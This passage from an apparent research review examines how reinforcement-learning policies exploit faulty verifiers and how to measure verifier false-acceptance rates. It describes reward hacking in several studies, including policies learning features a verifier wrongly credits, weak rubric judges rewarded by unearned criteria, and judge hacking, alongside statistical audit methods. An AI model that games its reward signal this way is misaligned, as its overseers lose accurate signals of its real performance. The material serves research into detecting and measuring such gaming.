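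Verifier errors can also spread while a policy gets worse. In another version of the experiment, the verifier accepted every output with a certain feature, whatever the answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to produce the feature, and its accuracy fell from 21% to less than 1%. This rules out the explanation that some of the earlier rise in FAR was just a side effect of the policy making more near-misses as it improved at arithmetic.

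Not every such feature was this harmful. The outcome depended largely on how often the policy already produced the feature and whether outputs with it were more or less likely than average to be correct. If they were more likely to be correct, training stalled at a mediocre level instead of collapsing. Features that the policy had trouble learning to produce caused little more than a delay.

The initial FAR predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers, which lowered its initial FAR, but both models ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. This is probably because errors on both sides roughly cancel out, while a one-sided range teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Choosing between these two verifiers by FAR or balanced accuracy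 before training would have meant picking the worse one.

However, a high FAR doesn't always mean a bad policy. When a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one at every tenth step, policies that would have stalled reached nearly normal accuracy. The faulty verifier's FAR still rose to 100% in most cases, because the policy learned to answer correctly while keeping the feature.

These patterns were simple and artificial, but process reward models, which score each step of a solution or task, provide evidence from learned verifiers. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a run in which the model's scores kept rising on validation data while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. It attributes this to the policy having moved too far from the outputs the reward model was trained on. To avoid this problem, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) keeps updating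 the process reward model during training, using the policy's new outputs and labels for their final results. According to Gupta and Joshi, a process reward model that stays fixed loses accuracy as training proceeds.

That loss of accuracy could be incidental, selected or both, and it doesn't by itself show that the FAR rose. The falling success rate is better evidence of selection, because an incidental rise in FAR comes from an improving policy.

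### Rubrics in medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed a natural verifier through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with a rubric of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model served as the verifier and judged whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged met. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Measured against a panel of three leading models from different companies, the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria before training, compared with about 5% for the strong one.

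Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same increase under the weak medical verifier. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

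The 65% is the share of new credits that are false, whereas the FAR is the share of all unmet criteria that the verifier credits. The former can rise even if the number of false credits stays the same, because genuine gains become rarer. For example, six false credits make up 38% of new credits when there are ten true ones, and 67% when there are three.

If genuine gains had become scarce because the policy had reached its limit, the strong-verifier runs should have shown the same increase in the share of credits that were false. They didn't, and the same starting model kept improving in those runs, so it still had room to learn. The weak verifier probably made genuine gains scarce by rewarding responses that didn't deserve credit. But the strong verifier also gives fewer false credits from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from more false credits and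 how much from fewer true ones.

The reward curves are more informative. Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose much less and then leveled off. The gap between the two rewards is the weight of falsely credited criteria minus the weight of falsely refused ones. Before training, falsely refused criteria made up only about 7% of the total in medicine and 4% in science, which limits how much a drop in false refusals could have widened the gap. The panel also found that the policy failed no more criteria than before, so the weak verifier's FAR very probably rose.

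Selection is the more likely cause, because the policy that gained less real skill accumulated more false credits. Having GPT-4o-mini grade the outputs of the policy trained with the strong verifier would test this directly. If GPT-4o-mini's FAR also rose on those outputs, growing skill would explain part of the increase. Each combination of verifier and subject has only one run, and the language models on the panel may share some of the verifiers' mistakes.

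Even a low FAR on the criteria didn't guarantee better answers. When judges used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong medical verifier to the original model on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model on 78%. The rubrics mostly rewarded content that should be present, and the trained policy's answers had become longer and less accurate.

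### Leaky tests that did little harm

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 programming exercises. One copy of each model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. After 400 steps, the copies of the main model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new exercises, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. About 15% of the main model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share hardly changed from the first quarter of training (14.5%) to the last (15.2%).

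The leaky tests did reward errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the positive reinforcement went to programs that failed the extra tests. But the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and these errors didn't become a larger share of the passing programs during training. Zhang then trained two of the models for 800 steps and again found no increase in that share. For one of them, though, a rise of about four points over the whole run would have gone undetected 63% of the time.

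Zhang tracked the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which can stay constant while the FAR changes. The share of all programs that were correct increased in both of the longer runs. Suppose that the share of programs passing the tests rises from 45% to 55%, that 15% of these are wrong throughout, and that the tests reject no correct programs. The FAR then rises from 11% to 15%, because the wrong programs that fail the tests become rarer. The results are therefore evidence that errors didn't take over the accepted outputs, but they don't show that the tests kept catching the same share of errors.

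*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which loose tests did matter. It compares two training runs on the same 4,889 software tasks, one with the original tests, which were all known to be too loose, and the other with stronger versions. The run with stronger tests was ahead at every matched step. It scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other run got no higher than 55.5 in 350. It's unclear whether the scale, the tasks or the looseness of the tests explains the difference from Zhang's result.

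Li and colleagues propose a different explanation for such disagreements, which is that the effect may depend on whether a verifier accepts the same mistake on many problems. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and had the verifier accept one wrong answer to each, so it always accepted the same share of possible wrong answers. Before training, 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, but rose to 16% when it was the same for all 64. The 16% figure varied widely between runs, and at three times the learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points.

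This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. If the verifier rejects a certain kind of wrong answer on most problems, training makes that kind of answer less likely on all of them, even where the verifier accepts it. If the verifier accepts it on most problems, it becomes more common. This could explain why Zhang's leaky tests did little harm. Their gaps differed from one exercise to the next, whereas the weak rubric verifier made a few general kinds of mistake across thousands of prompts. The explanation is still a hypothesis because nobody has tested it on models or tasks of realistic size.

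### What remains unmeasured

Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published verifier error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. For verifiers that compare responses with a reference answer, they treat the idea that these rates change during training as a hypothesis. Its main support is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that involved no training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed sets understate how often a policy in training produces false acceptances it can exploit, but they found no direct measurement of this. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

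Measuring the FAR requires correctness labels from a source other than the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a verifier that never rejects a correct output, a complete record of prompts, outputs, verdicts and model parameters looks the same whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong.

Two studies from October 2026 come closer. *VeriCUA* (2026) logged every verdict in two training runs for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and compared them with a program's findings about what the agents had done. One run used a verifier trained for the job, and the other used the same system without that training. The trained verifier agreed with the program more often, by 4.2 percentage points in the first half of the run and 3.2 points in the second. Its FRR was also lower (4.6% vs. 10.0%). But agreement combines both error rates, and each verifier judged a different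 policy, so the narrower lead could come from changes in the policies as well as in the verifiers.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares policies trained for 150 steps on a judge's verdicts with copies trained on correct labels, a control that can help separate selection from growing skill. The accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters rose by 5.4 percentage points with correct labels and stayed flat with the judge, so the judge's rewards held it back. For a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, neither reward produced a detectable gain. The study also tracks how many answers to unseen problems the judge accepts during training. If a policy's accuracy is flat, a rise in that number must come from a higher FAR or a lower FRR, and growing skill is unlikely to explain either.

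## Why checking a verifier on the current model's outputs can also mislead

Because a verifier's published error rates may describe old outputs, a team might test it on fresh outputs from the current policy throughout training and retrain it on the newest ones whenever its score drops. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this routine can ruin a verifier that was working well if the verifier checks only one part of what makes an output successful. In that case, the score can drop because the policy has improved.

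### How a perfect checker can score close to chance

Suppose an output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a language model solves GSM8K problems. F requires the response to put its final answer in a box, and M requires that answer to be correct. One verifier scores format and another scores correctness. A team tests the format verifier on fresh outputs, but the team's labels record only whether each output met both conditions.

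The test uses AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect verifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals balanced accuracy. Both measures depend on what kinds of failure occur, but not on how common failures are overall.

Here, some failures break F, and the others meet F but break M. Let q be the share of failures that meet F. A randomly chosen failure breaks F with probability 1 − q and meets it with probability q, so:

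AUC = (1 − q) × own + q × cross

"Own" is the chance that a success scores above a failure that breaks F, which is the comparison the format verifier is supposed to get right. "Cross" is the chance that a success scores above a failure that meets F. That failure differs from the success only in M, which the format verifier isn't meant to judge. The formula averages over kinds of failure, like the earlier one for the FAR.

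A perfect checker of F gives one score to every output that meets F and a lower score to every output that breaks it. Successes always meet F, so they score above all the failures that break it, and own is 1. They tie with the failures that meet F, so cross is 0.5. The AUC is therefore (1 − q) + q/2, or 1 − q/2. If a third of failures meet F, the AUC is 0.83. If the policy learns F so well that 97% of its failures meet it, the AUC is 0.515.

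Cieślak and Łubiński observed this with GSM8K and with a task in which small language models design 3D-printed engines. They trained the policies on pairs of better and worse outputs and kept the verifiers fixed. In the engine task, a design satisfies F if it is printable and fits the available space, and it satisfies M if its mass is close to a target. A program can check both conditions exactly.

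| | Engines, before training | Engines, after | GSM8K, before training | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that meet F | 26% | 87% | 42% | 98% |
| Outputs that succeed | 3% | 13% | 30% | 65% |
| q | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of the verifier for F | 0.802 | 0.532 | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Own | 0.951 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AUC of a perfect checker of F | 0.833 | 0.515 | 0.922 | 0.519 |

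Both verifiers are about as good as before at recognizing outputs that break F, although their AUCs make them seem to have collapsed. Across 57 comparisons, 1 − q/2, which contains no information about the verifier, predicted the measured AUC with an average error of 0.026. The AUC can also drop early, as in one engine run where q rose from 0.34 to 0.95 in the first 250 of 1,500 training steps and the AUC fell to 0.54. In a run that rewarded only the right mass, q stayed near a third and the AUC hardly moved.

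The low AUC matters to anyone who relies on the format verifier alone to catch every failure, because they would now miss nearly all of them. But the solution is a better check of M, since the format verifier still checks format correctly.

Doctors face a similar problem with models that predict complications. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to its warnings and prevent the drop, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model may become worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients after deployment because it is helping them, and that a model can cause harm even if it keeps predicting well. The cause differs somewhat because doctors act on the model's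 predictions, whereas a policy could learn F without ever seeing the verifier's scores.

### The score stops measuring the verifier

A team that knows q and the AUC can at best narrow own to a range, because cross could be anything from 0 to 1. That range runs from (AUC − q) / (1 − q) to AUC / (1 − q), within the limits of 0 and 1. With an AUC of 0.80 and q at 0.33, own must be at least 0.70, which is still useful to know. With an AUC of 0.532 and q at 0.97, own could be 0 if cross is 0.548, or 1 if cross is 0.518. The team then can't learn anything from the AUC about how well the verifier recognizes outputs that break F, and this is true whenever q is at least as large as both AUC and 1 − AUC.

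The team can't ignore the drop either, because a verifier that really has failed can produce the same drop. Cieślak and Łubiński also trained a different kind of design generator to raise the feasibility verifier's score. The verifier rated that generator's designs 99.99% likely to be feasible, but only 1.8% of them were.

### A worse verifier can score higher

Teams also use such scores to choose between verifiers. Suppose one verifier is better at recognizing outputs that break F, while the scores of another happen to contain some information about M. The second gets the higher AUC once q passes a threshold:

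threshold = own gap / (own gap + cross gap)

The own gap is the first verifier's lead on own, and the cross gap is the second's lead on cross. In the engine task after training, a perfect checker has an own of 1 and a cross of 0.5, while the learned verifier has 0.966 and 0.519. The learned verifier therefore has the higher AUC when q is above 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.019), or 0.64. At a q of 0.97, its AUC is 0.532, against 0.515 for the perfect checker. In GSM8K, the learned format verifier has a cross of 0.489, so it has no lead on cross to offset its errors, and the perfect checker has the higher AUC at every q.

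A verifier that predicts overall success has the highest possible AUC, so a team that keeps choosing verifiers by this test will tend to replace its specialized verifiers with general ones. That may be fine if the team needs a general predictor. In the engine task, though, a single verifier trained on overall success captured only about half of the improvement possible from choosing among 16 designs, while separate verifiers for feasibility and mass captured at least 90%. Cieślak and Łubiński caution that the mass verifier also estimated how far each design was from its target, so splitting the task won't always be better.

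They found a larger reversal in 5,427 Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions. F was the absence of annoyance and M the absence of gratitude, so a "success" was a comment that expressed neither. A simple word-based classifier trained to detect annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 for F but only 0.442 for success, because it usually gave grateful comments better scores than neutral ones. Adding the score of a gratitude classifier lowered the AUC for F to 0.570 but raised it for success to 0.681. The value of q was 0.52, far above the threshold of 0.13.

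This experiment involved no policy. Cieślak and Łubiński chose gratitude after looking for an emotion that would show the effect clearly. With their original choice, disapproval, the two scores differed by 0.006, which could be chance. The result shows that the reversal can happen with ordinary text, but not how often it does.

A related reversal has appeared in verifiers built from language models with 7 billion parameters. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to check individual steps of mathematical solutions. The labels came from people, from a language model, and from an automatic method that marks a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it.

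| Source of step labels | Right answers when choosing among eight solutions | Score for finding the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic method | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A team that judged these verifiers by final answers would pick the one that was worst at finding wrong steps. But the differences in the middle column could be due to chance, and a verifier trained on an older automatic dataset did worst on both tests. The formula doesn't apply directly either, because it assumes that an output that breaks F can never succeed, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found many such solutions, especially on hard problems. A good step verifier gives these solutions low scores, which counts against it when it is judged only by final answers.

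### Retraining can erase what the verifier had learned

Retraining the verifier on fresh outputs can teach it to predict overall success instead of F if the labels record only overall success. Even with correct labels for F, the training data will contain almost no examples of what to reject if the policy now rarely breaks F.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested both risks on a task in which language models configure programs that detect heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. Here, F means that the program is valid and stays within limits on delay, computation and memory, and M means that it detects heartbeats accurately. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, and the verifiers were either small neural networks or sets of decision trees.

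Training the policies removed most of the outputs that break F. Each policy produced 16 outputs per request, and an AUC can be calculated only for sets with both successes and failures. With training, the share of those sets with no output that broke F rose from 13% to 100% for Llama and from 36% to between 64% and 72% for Phi.

The verifiers had learned F from outputs produced before the policies were trained. Cieślak and Łubiński trained them further on the new outputs, then measured how well they still judged F on the old policies' outputs. They retrained on recordings from half of the test subjects and tested on recordings from the other half. The table shows AUC for F itself.

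| Verifier | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on labels for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained on correct labels for F | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on correct labels for F, with earlier outputs added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining on overall success reduced both tree-based verifiers almost to chance. They also got worse on outputs from Gemma-3-4B, which was not used in the retraining: the AUC for F fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.49 and 0.71. When the retrained verifiers helped choose one program out of 16, the chosen program broke a limit 1 to 6 percentage points more often and succeeded 2 to 6 points less often.

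Correct labels for F prevented most of this damage, but one verifier still fell to 0.765. Adding an equal number of outputs from before the policy's training fixed that too, and the AUC on Gemma's outputs stayed at 0.998 or above. The last two rows use the same kind of labels, so the difference comes from the earlier outputs, which still included failures that broke F.

The Reddit experiment also suggests that the kind of example matters more than the amount of data. With only eight annoyed comments to learn from, the classifier had an AUC for F of 0.545. Adding 80 randomly chosen comments raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606.

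Cieślak and Łubiński registered six predictions before the main ECG run, and five held. They correctly predicted the damage from success labels, the repair, the same two results on Gemma's outputs and the increase in broken limits. They also predicted that a verifier trained only on F would have a lower AUC for success on the trained policies' outputs than verifiers trained partly or wholly on success. It did in all four settings, although none of the other verifiers judged F better.

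The failed prediction was that retraining on success labels would raise the AUC for success by at least 0.05 for both Phi verifiers. It rose by 0.042 for one and fell by 0.012 for the other, so retraining can damage a verifier without improving the score that prompted it. A pilot study had informed three of the six predictions, including the failed one. The ten random splits also all drew on the same 12 test subjects, so the evidence is narrower than their agreement suggests.

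Cieślak and Łubiński later calculated the effect of retraining a verifier on success labels whenever its AUC for success dropped by 0.05. This rule would have triggered retraining in all four settings, even though every verifier still judged F perfectly. Retraining would have lowered the average AUC for F from 1.000 to 0.719 and raised the share of chosen programs that broke a limit from 14.8% to 17.9%. A rule based on the AUC for F on stored outputs would never have triggered retraining.

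Forgetting does harm only if the policy starts breaking F again, for example because the team switches to a new model or users start making different requests.

### Which practices are at risk

The score misleads only when a verifier checks one part of the task but is tested against the whole outcome. This would happen if teams judged a format checker, a safety filter or a single rubric criterion by whether the response succeeded overall. Training on rubrics comes close, because it combines the verdicts on each criterion into one reward. Cieślak and Łubiński cite a finding by Tyagi and colleagues (2026) that 17% to 26% of rubric criteria had become saturated under current policies, but they don't claim that any existing system runs the full cycle of testing and retraining.

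Mahmoud and colleagues' study of rubrics avoids the problem because its panel judged the same criteria as the verifier. The problem also doesn't arise for a verifier meant to judge the whole answer, like those Zhou and colleagues tested. If such a verifier does worse on fresh outputs, it is missing more of the current policy's errors or rejecting more of its correct answers.

A change in the mix of failures isn't enough to cause the collapse either. The feasibility verifier for engines had learned to detect both unprintable designs and designs too large for the available space. Training the policies nearly eliminated unprintable designs, and in one run 93% of the remaining infeasible designs were printable but too large. The verifier's AUC for feasibility was still 0.983, because it could detect both kinds of failure.

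Retraining on fresh outputs can also help. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reward models that score whole responses. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again from its original starting point. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. With one round, the policy's true score eventually fell below zero as the policy moved further from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive, even when the reward model was retrained on only the newest responses.

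Keeping the data from every round worked best, but much of that advantage may have come from having more data. A sample from all rounds that was no larger than the newest batch did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. The models were small (70 to 410 million parameters), but the results are evidence against a general rule that retraining on fresh outputs is harmful.

Some training methods already combine fresh outputs with other examples. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one model acts as both policy and verifier, so training could raise the reward by making the model's verdicts more lenient. To counter this, the method also trains the verifier on a fixed set of labeled examples and on replayed outputs that include the current policy's failures. Forgetting is less likely with this mixture than with retraining on fresh outputs alone.

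The formula for AUC is exact, but the evidence on retraining is limited to small verifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a language-model verifier or test a policy that keeps learning from a retrained one. In the ECG task, F is a set of resource limits that a program can calculate, so a real team wouldn't need a learned verifier for it. A verifier for a vaguer condition, such as whether a response is polite, would start with a lower AUC and might forget more or less than the small verifiers did.

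The direct way to avoid the misleading score is to label whether each output satisfies F and measure how well the verifier recognizes those that don't. A test that uses only the current policy's outputs works only while the policy still produces such failures, and it needs more labels as they become rarer. Once they disappear, the test has to include failures from earlier policies.

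## Estimating false acceptance when errors are rare

The precision of a FAR estimate depends on how many wrong outputs experts have labeled, and each one takes more work to find as the policy improves.

### How many labels an estimate takes

For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance L on each side of the estimate, an evaluator needs about this many wrong outputs:

wrong outputs needed = 1.96² × FAR × (1 − FAR) / L²

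Estimating a FAR near 50% to within an L of 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385, incorrect outputs. To find that many in a random sample, experts must label about 385 divided by the policy's error rate. Medical researchers do the same calculation with disease prevalence in place of the error rate, using Buderer's formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* turns into a chart.

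| Policy error rate | Random outputs to label, FAR near 50% (385 wrong outputs) | Random outputs to label, FAR near 10% (139 wrong outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 278 |
| 10% | 3,850 | 1,390 |
| 2% | 19,250 | 6,950 |
| 0.5% | 77,000 | 27,800 |

At the pace of Hard2Verify's graders, labeling 19,250 solutions would take about 48,000 hours.

The formula is an approximation that slightly underestimates the sample size needed. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, uses exact intervals and gets 158 sick people, rather than the formula's 139, for a sensitivity of 90% within 5 points. In the same tables, measuring a sensitivity of 70% within 2.5 points at a prevalence of 5% requires 26,580 people. Bujang advises against recruiting so many people just to show that a test is mediocre. That advice suits a new test that doctors can decline to adopt, but a team that already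 relies on a verifier has more reason to collect a large sample, even if the result is that the verifier is mediocre.

### What a sample without errors proves

Suppose experts label 1,000 random outputs and find 20 wrong ones, 12 of which the verifier accepted. The estimated FAR is 60%, with an exact 95% interval from 36% to 81%. If the verifier had accepted none of the 20, the approximate formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the FAR were certainly zero. The exact interval includes every FAR that could plausibly have produced that result, so it runs from zero to about 17%.

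If a sample of n items contains no wrong ones, the "rule of three" gives 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the share of items that are wrong. If that share is p, the chance of finding no wrong items among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a drug has none.

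The limit can be weak when it applies to accepted outputs. For example, suppose a verifier with a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 60% judges 100,000 outputs from a policy that errs 2% of the time.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 88,200 | 1,200 | 89,400 |
| Rejected | 9,800 | 800 | 10,600 |

Suppose experts have already found the 800 errors among the rejected outputs and now label 100 random accepted ones. They have a 26% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 2,682 outputs. The FAR could then be as high as 2,682 / 3,482, or 77%. To show that it is below 10%, experts would have to label about 3,000 accepted outputs and find no errors.

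*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. A grader who skims polished solutions may find no errors because they are hard to see, and the rule of three does not account for errors the grader missed.

### Labeling some accepted and some rejected outputs

Experts can't estimate the FAR by labeling only the rejected outputs. They would find errors at a higher rate, because 7.5% of the rejected outputs are wrong, compared with 1.3% of the accepted ones. But even if they labeled all 10,600 rejected outputs, they would find 800 errors and miss the 1,200 among the accepted outputs.

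Two-stage sampling solves this. The verifier judges everything, and experts then label a random sample from each pile. Suppose they label 1,000 rejected outputs and find 75 errors, and label 3,000 accepted outputs and find 40. These are about the numbers to expect. Each labeled output then counts as many times as the inverse of its sampling rate:

- Rejected: 75 × 10,600 / 1,000 = 795 errors
- Accepted: 40 × 89,400 / 3,000 = 1,192 errors

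The estimated FAR is 1,192 / 1,987, or 60%. The same labels give an error rate of 2.0% and an FRR of 10%. Without the weights, the FAR would appear to be 40 / 115, or 35%, because the experts sampled rejected outputs at almost three times the rate of accepted ones.

The 95% interval extends about 9 points on each side. An evaluator would need to label about 5,700 randomly sampled items for the same precision, so two-stage sampling reduces the labeling by about 30%. The reduction is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted pile, where errors are scarce with either method.

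The estimate depends heavily on those 40 errors, each of which represents about 30 errors in the full set. If the sample had happened to contain 30 errors, the estimated FAR would be 53%, and with 50 it would be 65%. Grading mistakes are also multiplied by about 30, so wrongly marking a few correct outputs as errors would noticeably raise the estimate.

An evaluator can divide the outputs into more than two groups, for example by the verifier's score, but the estimate's error depends on how many labels each group gets. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of its accuracy with 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. The confidence figures didn't have to be accurate, because they only determined the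 groups.

The same weighting works in a system that runs continuously. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to an expensive check, such as a human reader. It also sends a small random share of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject. When it adjusts its thresholds, it divides each result by the probability that the output was checked, so an error found while checking 2% of accepted outputs counts 50 times. The algorithm keeps the FAR near a chosen target, within a margin that depends on the amount of data, without any assumptions about the policy or the verifier. This suits a policy that keeps changing, but accepted errors affect the thresholds only when one of the occasional random checks finds them.

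### Verification bias in medicine

Verification bias is the medical name for the distortion that arises when mainly people who tested positive receive the reference standard.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

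The Begg–Greenes correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied people with each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%. For a single yes-or-no test, this is the same calculation as weighting by the inverse of the sampling rate.

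The correction assumes that only the test result affected who got the reference standard. If doctors also selected people for worrying symptoms, the 40 biopsies would overstate the cancer rate among people with normal scans. A team that labels only the accepted outputs that users complained about would make the same mistake. Sampling randomly within the accepted outputs and within the rejected outputs avoids it.

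Choosing the sample at random doesn't solve the problem of small numbers, though. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many of the 40 people with normal scans turn out to have cancer.

| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity | Corresponding FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 87% | 13% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A study of a self-administered swab for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no missed cases among the participants who had the reference examination. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

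They also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% received the reference standard. The corrected accuracy was about as uncertain as in a study of 100 patients, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time. Giving the reference standard to 60% of patients raised this coverage to 93%, but coverage fell to 67% when they arranged for those 60% to include almost no missed cases. The number of missed cases found therefore matters more than the total number of labels.

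### Inferring the error rate from verdicts

The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates the policy's accuracy from the verifier's verdicts. With the correct rates, an acceptance share of 89.4% gives an accuracy of (0.894 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 98%, or an error rate of 2%. With an outdated FAR of 10%, the formula gives an error rate of only 0.75%.

The 0.75% figure doesn't look wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula can return an impossible value, below 0% or above 100%, when the assumed rates don't fit the data. Here, that would happen only if the verifier accepted more than 90% of outputs, and it accepts slightly fewer.

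At low error rates, the formula is far more sensitive to the FRR than to the FAR. Fiedler shows that when the rates come from another model, a mistake in the FRR contributes to the bias in proportion to the share of outputs that are correct, and a mistake in the FAR in proportion to the share that are wrong. For a policy that errs 2% of the time, a one-point mistake in the FRR therefore causes 49 times as much bias as a one-point mistake in the FAR.

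| FAR used | FRR used | Estimated error rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 10% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 60% (correct) | 9% | 5.2% |
| 60% (correct) | 11% | −1.4% |
| 10% (outdated) | 10% (correct) | 0.75% |
| 10% (outdated) | 9% | 2.0% |

In the last row, two mistakes cancel out, so an estimate that matches the true error rate doesn't show that the FAR used to compute it is right.

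Edwards and colleagues' own example shows the same sensitivity. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had found one false positive among 32 people without HIV. Correcting for that rate gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the separate study had found no false positives, and −1% if it had found two. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticize the common practice of treating such rates as exactly known.

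Using a verifier can therefore take more labels than not using one. To estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, experts could label about 750 random outputs. With the Rogan–Gladen formula and this verifier, they would need about 37,000 labeled correct outputs just to measure the FRR precisely enough.

Lee and colleagues work out when the formula saves labels, assuming unlimited verdicts. If the FAR and FRR are equal, both must be below about 15% for a policy that is right half the time and, by their condition, below about 1.9% for one that is right 98% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to save labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

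Choi and colleagues found that only 6 of 56 policy-verifier pairs would save labels on MMLU-Pro, and none would on a benchmark with images. Even these results are optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the effort of finding wrong outputs to label.

An evaluator also cannot work backward from the totals to the FAR. Even if the 2% error rate is known exactly, an acceptance share of 89.4% implies a FAR of 60% if the FRR is 10%, but 36% if the FRR is 9.5%.

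### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates a policy's accuracy without separate estimates of FAR and FRR. Experts label a small random sample of outputs. The evaluator subtracts the share of the sample that the verifier accepts from the share that is correct, then adds the difference to the verifier's acceptance share for all outputs. In a typical sample of 1,000 outputs from the example, 980 are correct and the verifier accepts 894. The difference is 8.6 points, so the estimated accuracy is 89.4% + 8.6% = 98%.

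Plain PPI is unbiased but inefficient when errors are rare. The verifier misclassifies 11% of outputs, though only 2% of outputs are wrong, so the correction adds more noise than it removes. For the same precision, plain PPI would need about five times as many labels as an estimate that ignores the verifier.

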